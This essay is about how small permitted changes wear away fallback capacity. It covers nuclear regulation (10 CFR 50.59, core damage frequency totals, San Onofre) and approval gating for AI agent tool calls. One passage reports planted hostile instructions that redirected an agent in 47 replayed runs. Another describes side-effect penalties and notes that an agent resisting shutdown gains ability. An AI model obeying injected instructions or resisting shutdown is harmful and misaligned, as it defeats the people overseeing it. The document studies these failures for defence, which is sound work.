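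The evidence for lasting skill loss in experienced professionals is therefore thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians and found only the Polish study. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the combined evidence from earlier technologies points against such loss. The case for worrying about people who never learn the work is stronger. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* expects AI to add to doctors' abilities overall, but warns that those early in their careers may fail to acquire essential skills if they rely on it too much.

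### What an employer could count

A workforce can become less able to do the work by hand even if nobody forgets how. People move to other departments or retire, and their replacements take a job that no longer includes the manual work. Most of these staffing and job changes leave a record.

| Cause of the loss | What the employer could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reassignment | Trained people now in other departments | Whether they could come back in time |
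| Retirement | Trained people who have left, and the ages of the rest | What they knew but never wrote down |
| Hiring for the automated job | Recruits with no manual training | Recruits who learned informally or elsewhere |
| Lack of practice | Months since each person last did the work by hand, if anyone logs it | How well that person would do it now |

Suppose the electricity utility has 20 dispatchers, all of whom know the paper routine when the software arrives. Each year 10 per cent of those who know it leave, and their replacements learn only the software. About 12 dispatchers will still know the routine after five years, seven after ten and four after fifteen. Suppose also that each shift has four dispatchers, assigned without regard to who knows the routine, and needs at least two who do. The chance that a shift has enough falls to 85 per cent after five years, 44 per cent after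 ten and 16 per cent after fifteen. The personnel department could calculate this from its own files in an afternoon, but no single resignation or transfer would prompt it to, because each is an ordinary event and the department fills every vacancy.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone who once knew the routine can still use it. The four who remain after fifteen years may not have touched a paper ticket since. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, notes that each decision to hand a task to AI may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. It describes this kind of loss as easy to detect, because people do worse in assessments they used to pass. But the loss shows up only if someone assesses them without the AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people did better with AI than they did afterwards on their own, so an employer who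 looks only at daily output could easily miss the decline.

Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule periods of work with the software turned off. The results without AI would provide the information missing from the table's last row.

Writing the work down helps with some tasks more than others. Hamburg's list of spare parts was valuable because a list can hold everything a person needs to know about a part number. But when a machine is faulty, Bainbridge argued, procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill the gaps, and training people only to follow instructions prepares them poorly for this.

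### Skills that nobody needs to keep

Practice takes time, and some of it would be wasted. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilot. They argue that a shift in skills is not harmful in itself, but becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, working badly or misleading.

Bainbridge's paper helps to identify when nobody needs to be able to do the work by hand. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down, and nobody has to know how to run it manually. If a failure develops within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, even a well-practiced person could not respond in time. The plant then needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. A company can also let a manual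 skill go if a second automated system can do the work and does not share the first system's weaknesses.

Even then, people may need the skill to check the automated system while it is running. A clinic whose polyp software fails could perhaps postpone routine examinations for a few days, but its doctors also need to spot growths that the software misses when it is working. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter printed alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, warn that endoscopists who wait for the software's marks may overlook unmarked growths. Doctors therefore need this skill in their daily work, and giving it up would be a mistake even if the software never stopped working.

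The conditions lead to different conclusions for different parts of Hydro. If a press that makes window frames stops, the company loses sales. Heavy machinery that loses power in an uncontrolled way can injure people, as Molland told Briggs, so somebody has to know how to keep it running or stop it safely. The company might reasonably let staff lose the skill of running a particular press by hand, but printing the orders once a week costs almost nothing and kept Lichtervelde working.

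Where the skill is worth keeping, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. This would interrupt work much less than the 72 hours without AI that one proposal would require. Some operators may welcome it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

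## How nuclear regulators add up small permitted changes

The owner of an American nuclear power station has less freedom than Norsk Hydro, which could decide for itself how many manual controls to remove from its factories. This is because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the plant on the understanding that its emergency generators and backup cooling pumps would work if the normal equipment failed. Engineers at a plant regularly replace valves, revise procedures and reroute cables, and the NRC could not usefully review every change. Since 1962 a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, has let owners make some of them without asking first.

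### What an owner may change alone

Every plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and the calculated effects of a set of accidents. An owner planning a change first screens it to decide whether it affects any function the report describes. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the "minimal increase" standard, gives the example of a pump's bearings. The report may mention only the pump, but the owner still has to check new bearings because they could affect how well the pump works.

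If the change does affect such a function, the owner evaluates it against eight criteria. A change that meets any of them needs a licence amendment, which involves an NRC review and gives the public a chance to request a hearing. Four of the criteria concern increases in how often accidents happen, how likely equipment is to malfunction, and how much radiation people would receive after an accident or a malfunction. Others concern new types of accident and new methods of calculation.

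Before 1999, a plant owner needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read strictly, that wording covered any increase, and the NRC concluded that it burdened the industry without clearly improving safety. Owners now need approval only if a change would cause more than a minimal increase. The NRC reasoned that its limits were cautious enough that a minimal increase would not have changed its original decision to license the plant.

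Whether an increase in accident frequency or malfunctions is minimal is mostly a matter of engineering judgement. If an increase is so small or uncertain that an engineer cannot reasonably conclude that anything has changed, the owner may treat it as no increase. This is sensible for a single change, but small increases can add up. Suppose engineers cannot detect a rise in accident frequency of less than 2 per cent. Twenty changes that each raise it by 1.5 per cent would make accidents about 35 per cent more frequent (1.015²⁰ ≈ 1.35), and the owner could honestly record each as no increase.

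### The test for radiation dose

The test for radiation is more exact, because the safety report already contains a calculated dose for each accident and the regulations set a limit. The difference between the two is the remaining margin. An increase is minimal if it uses no more than 10 per cent of that margin and the new dose does not exceed a guideline value. The guideline comes from the manual that NRC staff use to review safety reports, and for some accidents it is far below the legal limit. If *D* is the current calculated dose, *L* the limit and *G* the guideline, then:

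largest increase allowed = the smaller of 0.1 × (*L* − *D*) and *G* − *D*

One of the NRC's worked examples is an accident during the handling of nuclear fuel. A change to the plant would raise the calculated thyroid dose for a person at the site boundary from 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to 70 rem. The limit is 300 rem, so the margin before the change is 250 rem, and the owner may use 25 rem of it. The increase is 20 rem and the new dose is below the guideline of 75 rem, so the owner may make the change. The table compares this example with two others from the notice.

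| Accident dose, before and after the change | Limit | Increase | 10% of remaining margin | Guideline | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling, 50 to 70 rem | 300 | 20 | 25 | 75 | No |
| Fuel handling, 25 to 65 rem | 300 | 40 | 27.5 | 75 | Yes |
| Control room staff, 4 to 4.5 rem | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | None given | Yes |

The second change needs approval, even though it leaves the plant with a lower dose than the first, because the test measures the size of the increase. Two smaller increases could reach the same 65 rem without approval. A change from 25 to 45 rem would add 20 rem, below the 27.5 rem allowed, and a later change from 45 to 65 rem would add another 20, below the 25.5 rem then allowed. The NRC would presumably object if an owner split one project in two to avoid approval, but two unrelated projects several years apart could have the same effect without anyone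 intending it.

### What is left after ten steps

If an owner used the full 10 per cent allowance every time, and no guideline applied, the margin after *n* changes would be:

remaining margin = starting margin × 0.9ⁿ

If each change uses a tenth of the remaining margin, less than half of the original margin is left after seven changes and about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) after ten. A plant that started with a calculated dose of 50 rem and a margin of 250 rem would then have a margin of 87 rem and a calculated dose of 213 rem, more than four times the original. It would have made all ten changes without prior NRC approval.

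In the fuel-handling example, the fixed guideline value of 75 rem stops the loss of margin, which the percentage limit only slows. The first full step raises the dose from 50 rem to 75 rem, leaving the owner practically no allowance for further increases. The only exception is for differences of about 0.1 rem, which the NRC regards as within the error of the calculation.

Even without a guideline, the owner could never cross the legal limit this way, because each change uses only a tenth of the remaining margin. The allowance shrinks from 25 rem for the first change to less than 10 rem for the tenth. Changes that once needed no approval therefore begin to need it, which is the opposite of what happened at Rogers.

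### Judging each change against the plant as it now is

During the 1999 revision, two commenters worried that they would have to search all their past evaluations for the right starting point. The NRC replied that they wouldn't have to, but that owners must judge a change against the existing plant rather than the plant as first licensed. Owners must also count recent changes that the safety report doesn't yet include.

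This baseline keeps the calculations accurate. If an owner has already installed a slower pump, an engineer who uses the old pump's flow rate will miscalculate the effect of the next change. However, each evaluation then leaves out the total increase. The tenth evaluation in the run above would compare 203 rem with 213 and find an increase of about 10, although the dose would have risen by 163 rem over the ten changes. All ten evaluations would be on file, so anyone could add up the increases, but the 10 per cent test does not require it.

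The baseline also moves when a plant gets safer. Some commenters objected that an owner who had reduced a dose might later need permission to return to the old level. For example, if an owner cut the fuel-handling dose from 50 rem to 20, going back to 50 would be an increase of 30 rem, which exceeds the allowance of 28. Requiring permission could discourage voluntary improvements, but it also makes them harder to undo without anyone noticing.

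An organisation can use both baselines. It can compare each change with the present state to predict that change's effect, and with a fixed earlier state to find the total effect of all changes since then. Researchers who try to limit the side effects of AI agents face a similar choice of baseline.

### Why losing a backup never counts as minimal

A change that would break a specific commitment to redundancy, diversity or separation needs approval however little it seems to increase risk, because the NRC treats it as more than minimal. Redundancy means having more equipment than the job needs, such as two pumps where one would do. Diversity means using different kinds of equipment, so that one defect cannot disable all of it. Separation means keeping equipment apart, so that one fire or flood cannot damage all of it.

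If two independent pumps each fail one time in 100, removing one makes total failure a hundred times as likely, but on an ordinary day the plant runs as before. Running both pumps' cables through the same duct could raise the risk by a similar amount, although each pump would still pass its own test. An engineer judging by everyday performance would probably call either change minor.

The flat rule does not prohibit these changes, but it requires the owner to ask permission before removing the first backup. If the electricity utility had committed in writing to keep two working logins to its address database, an administrator would need permission to close either one. When the administrator asked, the dispatchers could still get into the database and someone could still refuse the request.

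The rule also allows ordinary replacements. An owner may generally replace a motor-operated valve with an air-operated one if the new valve meets the requirements for quality and redundant power, and cannot fail in ways the safety analysis does not already cover. But the rule protects only commitments that someone has made. If Rogers never committed to keeping its repair network separate from its core, a similar rule would not have protected that separation.

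### Core damage frequency

When a change does need approval, an owner can support the application with an estimate of how the change would affect the plant's overall risk. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that would severely damage the fuel. A frequency of 10⁻⁴ means one such accident in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers estimate this frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the many ways equipment and people could fail.

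| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | How the NRC normally treats the application |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not consider it |

The NRC deliberately treats these boundaries as approximate. It applies a second set, each ten times lower, to accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby could be protected. Even when the calculated risk is low, an owner also has to show that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and several layers of defence.

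Twenty changes of 9 × 10⁻⁷ would all fall in the first row, but together they would add 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the largest increase that the NRC would normally consider in one application. Whether that matters depends on the plant's starting risk. A plant at 3 × 10⁻⁵ would finish at 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, well below 10⁻⁴, but one at 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ would finish at 1.03 × 10⁻⁴. None of the twenty applications would automatically have required the second plant's owner to calculate the total. The NRC expects an owner to look for ways to reduce risk if there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴, but this plant would be only 3% above it.

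### Keeping the running total

The NRC's preferred solution, given in Section C.6.3.2 of the guide, is for the owner's risk model to already include the effects of past applications, so that each new calculation starts from the right total. The owner should submit a list of any changes that the NRC has reviewed but the model does not yet include. For each change, the list should give the calculated increase or decrease in risk, the equipment and procedures affected, any qualitative argument the owner made, any compensating measures the owner promised, and the results of monitoring since.

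A list like this gives reviewers the information that those in the opening example lacked. It also shows NRC staff whether an owner uses risk calculations only to justify increases in risk or sometimes also to reduce it. If an application takes the plant close to one of the numerical boundaries, the owner should also discuss the combined effect of earlier changes and the trend in risk.

The list covers only changes that owners submitted for review. Changes that an owner approved alone under 10 CFR 50.59 count toward the total only when someone updates the risk model. The guide is voluntary and sets no separate limit on the sum of the increases. Its only fixed number for total risk is 10⁻⁴, so a plant that starts at 10⁻⁵ could become several times riskier and still be below it.

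Adding up the increases can also give the wrong answer if the changes interact, as they do when the utility closes its two logins. Rerunning the model with all the changes included is therefore better than adding up twenty separate results, provided the model represents the interaction. The NRC acknowledges that such effects are sometimes difficult to model.

Owners may also request several changes at once and use reductions in risk to offset increases. In 1999 the NRC worried that a harmful change could be approved because a helpful one in the same evaluation offset it. The guide therefore asks owners to examine each change separately and as part of the package. They should not accept more risk from a fairly common fault in exchange for less risk from a rare earthquake, even if the total risk stays the same, because that could weaken the defence the plant is most likely to need.

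Some changes affect hundreds of similar parts at once. For example, an owner might ask to test a whole class of valves less often because the effect on each valve looks slight. The NRC is concerned that the valves could deteriorate together from a common cause that nobody anticipated. Where the effects are uncertain, it expects the owner to introduce the change gradually and monitor the equipment for deterioration.

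### Equipment that is out of service together

A plant can also lose its backups temporarily, when technicians take them apart for maintenance. Suppose it has two emergency generators and needs only one, and each fails to start one time in 50. The plant would lose emergency power one time in 2,500 with both generators available, and one time in 50 with one taken apart. If two crews each plan to work on a different generator that day, and each assumes the other generator is available, both will calculate a risk of one in 50, but the actual risk is 100 per cent because neither generator can start.

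Paragraph (a)(4) of the NRC's maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires the owner to assess and manage the increase in risk before maintenance begins. Planners therefore have to consider all the equipment that will be out of service at the same time, instead of checking each job alone. They count a pump that broke yesterday in the same way as one that a crew plans to dismantle. This assessment is closer to a state check than the review under 10 CFR 50.59 is, because it depends on what is working today and not only on the proposed change. The plant's operating limits also restrict how long some equipment may be unavailable.

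A temporary loss can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. In its 1999 notice, the NRC says that taking a component out for maintenance needs no evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59, but that leaving it out for a long time seems no different from removing it. An ordinary organisation could easily miss this. A server that is "down for repairs" may stay down for a year, and no reviewer will receive a change request because nobody has asked to retire it.

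### The San Onofre steam generators

At the San Onofre plant in California, a large change went wrong even though the owner, Southern California Edison, used this process. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes. Radioactive water from the reactor flows through them and boils clean water on the outside, so a leak lets radioactive water escape from the reactor's circuit. Edison replaced the steam generators in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 a year later. It concluded that the replacement itself did not need NRC approval, although some related changes to the plant's operating limits did.

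On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 began to leak. The leak released a tiny amount of radioactivity, but inspectors found that more than 100 tubes had worn significantly by rubbing against each other after less than a year of operation. The company never restarted either unit and announced in June 2013 that it would close them permanently.

The screening had been faulty. NRC (2016) reported that the company had changed at least 14 of the calculation methods described in its safety report but had identified none of them as needing evaluation. The company had also replaced a computer program for calculating stresses with another, and evaluated this as an adjustment to the existing method when it was a change to a new one. A new method needs NRC approval for that particular use. The company later cited examples of the program's approval, but three were research reports prepared for the NRC,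 which do not count as approval.

The 1999 notice explains that regulators control calculation methods because an owner could otherwise make a change look acceptable by altering the calculation. The owner could first adopt a more generous method and update the safety report, then make a physical change that would have failed under the old method, and each step would look acceptable by itself.

However, the screening errors probably did not cause the leak. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) attributes it to a design error that left the flow of water and steam around the tubes more severe than anyone expected. The review calls the screening faults "tangential" because 10 CFR 50.59 is used to determine who must approve a change, on the assumption that engineers have already verified the design. The company was separately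 responsible for that verification, and the NRC found that the company had not done it properly.

The NRC's Inspector General was more critical than Dapas and his co-authors, who were senior NRC officials reviewing their own agency's work. NRC inspectors had found no problems when they examined the company's evaluation in 2009, and the Inspector General concluded that they had missed opportunities to identify weaknesses. Inspectors who returned after the leak agreed with the company that it had not needed an amendment. But the NRC never inspected the issue of the 14 methods, which arose after the company had decided to close the plant. In a full licence review, more experts would have examined the design before operation, although they might also have missed the error.

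San Onofre shows that a running total misses any change nobody identifies for evaluation, although the case involved one large project and is not evidence about how small changes accumulate. The 14 methods were missing at the first stage, before anyone could have judged whether their effects were minimal. Dapas and colleagues point out that NRC inspectors examine only a sample of owners' decisions, so later inspection cannot be relied on to find every omission.

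### How good the risk model has to be

The running total also needs a model that matches the plant. The NRC expects the model to represent the plant as built and operated, including the effects of earlier changes. An outdated model might still include a backup pump that no longer works, and every later calculation would then include that pump as a working backup.

Even up-to-date models are incomplete. Many cover some hazards or operating conditions less thoroughly than others, and the NRC says nobody can yet explicitly calculate the influence of organisational performance. If experienced operators retire, the calculated core damage frequency may hardly change unless someone revises the model's estimates of human error. The difference between 9 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ can also be much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so a change just under the boundary is not clearly safer than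 one just over it.

These weaknesses are a good reason to keep protecting backups outright as well as calculating risk. An engineer cannot put a probability on a failure that nobody has thought of, but a second pump of a different kind may still work when that failure happens. The NRC gives much the same reason for requiring several layers of defence even when the calculated risk is low.

### What changed in 2026

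In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a new licensing framework for reactors, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported. The framework is optional and leaves the older licensing routes in place, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). So it did not by itself replace 10 CFR 50.59 for existing plants.

Regulatory Guide 1.261 followed on 11 June. It accepts an alternative to the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 for plants whose licences rest more heavily on a risk model (NRC, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, 2026). To use the alternative, an owner must request an exemption from the ordinary rule. The draft (NRC, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, 2025) applied only to reactors not cooled by ordinary water, which excluded every large commercial reactor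 now running in the United States. The 50.59 criteria suit the new designs poorly because the NRC wrote them for a different kind of safety report.

A proposal in July 2026 would affect existing plants much more by letting owners use core damage frequency when deciding under 10 CFR 50.59 whether they need approval. In 1999 the NRC refused to use the numbers in Regulatory Guide 1.174 for this purpose, partly because it had designed them for changes that its own staff would review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the NRC, considers risk models mature enough now, according to its letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

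Under the proposal, an owner could make a change without the regulator's approval if it added less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year to core damage frequency and the plant's total stayed below 10⁻⁴. The condition on the total is stricter than Regulatory Guide 1.174, which does not require a figure for the total when changes are very small. Even so, a plant with a total of 5 × 10⁻⁵ could make nearly a hundred changes of almost the full size, and so nearly double its calculated risk, before reaching the limit. Each change would also have to maintain adequate safety margins and layers of defence.

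The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal overall but was concerned about those last two conditions. Deciding whether a plant still has adequate margins and layers of defence takes a lot of judgement, and the draft guidance includes little on how to do it. NRC staff check that judgement when owners apply for approval, but nobody would check it in advance if owners approved the changes themselves. The committee recommended that inspectors focus on these judgements in early audits. The proposal would also let owners with an approved quality programme change some computer models without a separate review, which makes San Onofre's trouble with changed methods newly relevant. Comments closed on 31 August, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026).

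### What an organisation could copy without a risk model

An electricity utility is unlikely to build a probabilistic model of its paper dispatch routine, but it doesn't need one to adopt the flat protection of backups. It could write down a few commitments, such as two working logins to the address database and telephones that do not share a network with the dispatch software. Anyone who wanted to break one would need approval from the person responsible for the fallback. The list should be short, because the NRC's experience before 1999 suggests that requiring approval for every possible loss creates a lot of work for little benefit. Busy reviewers may also start to approve requests without reading them.

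The utility could copy the combination of a limit and a lower guideline for things it can count. Suppose it has 20 dispatchers who know the paper routine and decides that it must never have fewer than eight. A department head could approve transfers until 12 were left, and a director would have to approve each one after that. Nobody would need to estimate a probability, and a transfer that was harmless with 20 dispatchers would get a closer look with 12. Retirements would have to count too, because people can leave without a transfer request.

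The utility could also easily copy the running list. For each change that affects the fallback, it could record what changed, which fallback condition was affected and whether anyone promised a substitute. If the list goes back to the last time the fallback was shown to work, a reviewer can compare the next request with the arrangements at that time as well as with the current ones. The same list could support a cumulative limit on an AI agent's changes.

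The utility could list everything that is temporarily unavailable in one place, with a return date for each item. A supervisor about to send the radios for repair would then see that the landlines were already out of order. If an item missed its date, the utility would treat the loss as permanent and seek the approval that a permanent removal needs.

Another precaution, drawn from San Onofre, is to have someone outside the department that makes the changes regularly examine a sample of those it considered irrelevant to the fallback. At the utility, these might include a new telephone contract, a clean-up of shared folders and the closure of a login unused for ninety days.

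## Checking an AI agent's actions one at a time

Nuclear inspectors check only a sample of the changes that plant owners approve for themselves, but software can check every action an AI agent proposes. An agent acts by calling tools, which are small programs that edit a file, send a message or delete a record. Another program can intercept each call and either run it or hold it until a person approves. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose basing that choice on whether anyone could reverse the action, which is close to what the owner of a fallback needs to know.

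### Five classes of action

Their scheme sorts actions into five reversibility classes, each with a suggested rule.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance |
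| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials and availability also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act autonomously |

An action must meet three conditions to count as exactly restorable. First, a full record of the earlier state must exist, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the agent must already be able to restore that state without a person's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An edit to a private file with a saved copy can meet all three conditions. A message to a customer fails the third, even if the agent can later delete it from the server.

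A call with several effects takes the class of its most serious effect, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. By default, the software holds R2, R3 and R4 calls for approval and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the agent's existing permissions. An organisation can lower some calls to R1 by saving a copy first, but the original class applies unless the software receives confirmation of the copy before the call runs.

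### What the rule would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1 and 115 in R4. The protocol lets a tool's maker mark the tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no hint for a refund or any other form of compensation. For 61 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the hints and the classes gave different results on whether a person should approve the call.

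The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an agent to see which calls the rule would have held. The agent was based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, somebody had planted hostile instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the call responsible in 29 of the 47. The rule would have held that call in all 29 runs. A simpler rule that holds every write and allows every read would have held it in 18.

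All 11 extra cases came from treating fetching a web page as a possible leak, since the request itself can carry data out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted these fetches as ordinary reads, the figure fell back to 18. The perfect score is therefore mostly evidence about one kind of leak. Holding a call prevents harm only if the reviewer then refuses it, and the volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues often failed to do so.

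The software would have requested approval 1,904 times in the 1,209 runs without an attack, or about 1.6 times per run. The simpler rule would have led to 1,895 requests. The agent originally succeeded in 770 of those runs, but only 119 of those 770 would have finished without an interruption. Holding only high-severity actions for approval would have led to 1,087 requests, but would have caught just 9 of the 29 harmful calls.

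### How far to trust the labels

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the existing labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. This is weak validation, and even the matches are not independent confirmation, because Sufi is a co-author and approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings.

The disagreement was greatest over R1. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, and Sufi rated 30 of them in a higher class. The default rule allows R1 calls without approval, so if Sufi's ratings are right, nearly every tool in the class would run without the approval it should require. R1 is also the class that depends most on a working way to undo actions.

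In some practical tests, a saved copy restored a file exactly if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. If a colleague had changed it, restoring the whole copy erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A more careful method merged the two versions and kept the colleague's work, but it had to leave the agent's edit in place where the changes overlapped. An action that is easy to reverse on the day can therefore be hard to reverse a month later.

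### When an earlier step has closed the way back

Each class is assigned to a single call, on the assumption that the way to undo that call exists. Suppose the electricity utility's file server keeps old versions of every document for a year. An agent asks to cut this to 30 days to save storage, and a manager approves. The next day the agent replaces the paper dispatch manual with a short guide to the dispatch software. The editing tool is labelled R1 because the server keeps old versions, so nobody has to approve the edit. A month later the server deletes the last copy of the manual. At PocketOS one request destroyed both the data and its backups. In this example the loss takes two requests, and each looks recoverable when the agent makes it.

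Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that labels can go out of date when tools or their surroundings change. They also say they did not test what happens when saved copies expire, permissions change or access is withdrawn. These are all common ways for a fallback to become unreliable.

The software keeps a record of some earlier steps. Once an agent has read data, any later call that could send data out becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. This lets the software catch the combination of reading a customer's file and posting to a website, even though each step may be harmless alone. It keeps no similar record of recovery routes. A programmer could add one, so that every document lost its R1 label after somebody shortened how long old versions are kept. In the replay, each run began with an empty record, but this one would have to persist across runs because a fallback can decay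 over several months. Several agents can contribute to that decay, as can people whose changes never pass through the software.

An agent could also check that a change can be undone just before making it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent should pause when it cannot confirm something that its next action depends on, run one limited check, and hand over to a person if the check fails. In preliminary tests on 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and scored 75 to 92 per cent for usability on authorised ones. At the utility, a check for year-old versions of the manual would have stopped the edit. But somebody would have had to specify that requirement beforehand, and the pause still happens only when the agent is about to act.

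### Five steps at the utility

Suppose an agent looks after the utility's computer systems and staff roster, and over several months it takes or omits the five steps in the table. Waghmare and Sufi do not classify these steps, but their definitions suggest the following classes.

| Step | Likely class | Does a person have to approve? | What the class leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the dispatchers' unused account | R3 | Yes | Whether any other login still opens the address database |
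| Reassigning the last trained dispatcher | R1 for the roster entry, R3 for the person | Depends on the label | Skill that fades while the dispatcher is away |
| Archiving the paper instructions | R1 | No | Whether dispatchers can reach the archive in an outage |
| Letting the database server's certificate lapse | None | No | Everything |
| Postponing a security patch | None | No | Everything |

Only the account closure is certain to reach a person, who will see an account that nobody has used for ninety days. Whether the reassignment reaches a person depends on how it is classed. A class should cover an action's consequences as well as the record it changes, so a careful labeller would choose R3, but one who started from a tool's name, such as "update roster", might well choose R1.

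Archiving the instructions is correctly labeled R1, since the agent can move them back in a second. But the label depends on what the agent can restore, and the dispatchers will want the instructions when the automated systems are down. The agent and the archive may be down at the same time.

The software does not classify the lapsed certificate or the postponed patch because there is no call to classify. Lowering the approval threshold would not help, since even a rule that held every call for approval would miss omissions. If the agent recorded the postponement by changing a date on a ticket, the software would assess that edit, which is easy to reverse, and still miss the unpatched server. To review omissions, the utility would need a check triggered by date, such as an alarm thirty days before each certificate expires.

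### Penalties for side effects

Researchers ran into the problem of inaction several years earlier, in work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They wanted agents to avoid damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, did this by subtracting a penalty at every step:

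total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The quantity *d* measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. An agent told to cross a room would then walk around a vase, because breaking it would lower the agent's score more than the detour would. An agent told to make an omelette could still break eggs, because the reward would outweigh the penalty.

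The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when somebody switched the agent on. Using it also penalises the agent for changes it did not cause. In a small simulated restaurant, this led the agent to take sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. The inaction baseline avoids this problem by using the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. But with this baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

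*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline, which is the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action then counts once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its own work. Nuclear plant owners use a similar baseline when they judge a change against the plant's current state.

To calculate *d*, Krakovna and colleagues used relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world:

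*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(reach(*b*, *s*) − reach(*c*, *s*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *s*. The term reach(*b*, *s*) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could get from the baseline *b* to *s*, and reach(*c*, *s*) is the same measure from the current state *c*. If there are ten states, all fully reachable from the baseline, and an action puts three out of reach, *d* is 0.3. An older measure gave the maximum penalty to any irreversible action, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was the same as for breaking one.

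Turner and colleagues measured goals instead of states. They gave the agent a set of extra goals and penalised any change in how well it could pursue them, a method they called attainable utility preservation:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains ability. In small simulated worlds, as few as five randomly chosen goals were enough to make the agent behave cautiously, although nobody had told it which side effects to avoid.

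If relative reachability measured what the dispatchers could do, it would distinguish between closing the utility's first login and closing its second. Closing the first would leave *d* at zero, but closing the second would put every state that requires customers' addresses out of reach. The reversibility classes would label both closures R3. But the published penalties measure what the *agent* can do, so if it has its own login, closing the dispatchers' logins would add almost no penalty.

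### Small losses do add up

A stepwise comparison can still give the right total. After each action, compare readiness with what it would have been if the agent had skipped that action, and call the difference the loss for that step. If readiness stays the same whenever the agent does nothing, each step starts where the previous one ended, so the losses add up exactly:

loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ = readiness at the start − readiness at the end

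In the run of twenty changes of 3 per cent each, the losses add up to about 46 points, which is the whole fall in readiness. A reviewer who only checks that each loss is under a limit of 5 points, and doesn't record the losses, will approve all twenty changes without seeing the total.

Training an agent with a penalty would count all 46 points of lost readiness against it, but would not cap the loss. If each change earns 4 units of reward and each point of lost readiness subtracts 1, all twenty changes together earn 80 and lose 46, so the agent makes them all.

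Adding up the losses also fails when an action's effect comes later. Suppose an agent turns off a certificate's automatic renewal in March, and the certificate expires in June. The loss in March is zero because the dispatchers can still open the database, and the loss in June is zero because the certificate expires whether or not the agent does anything that day. The total is therefore zero, even though the dispatchers can no longer open the database.

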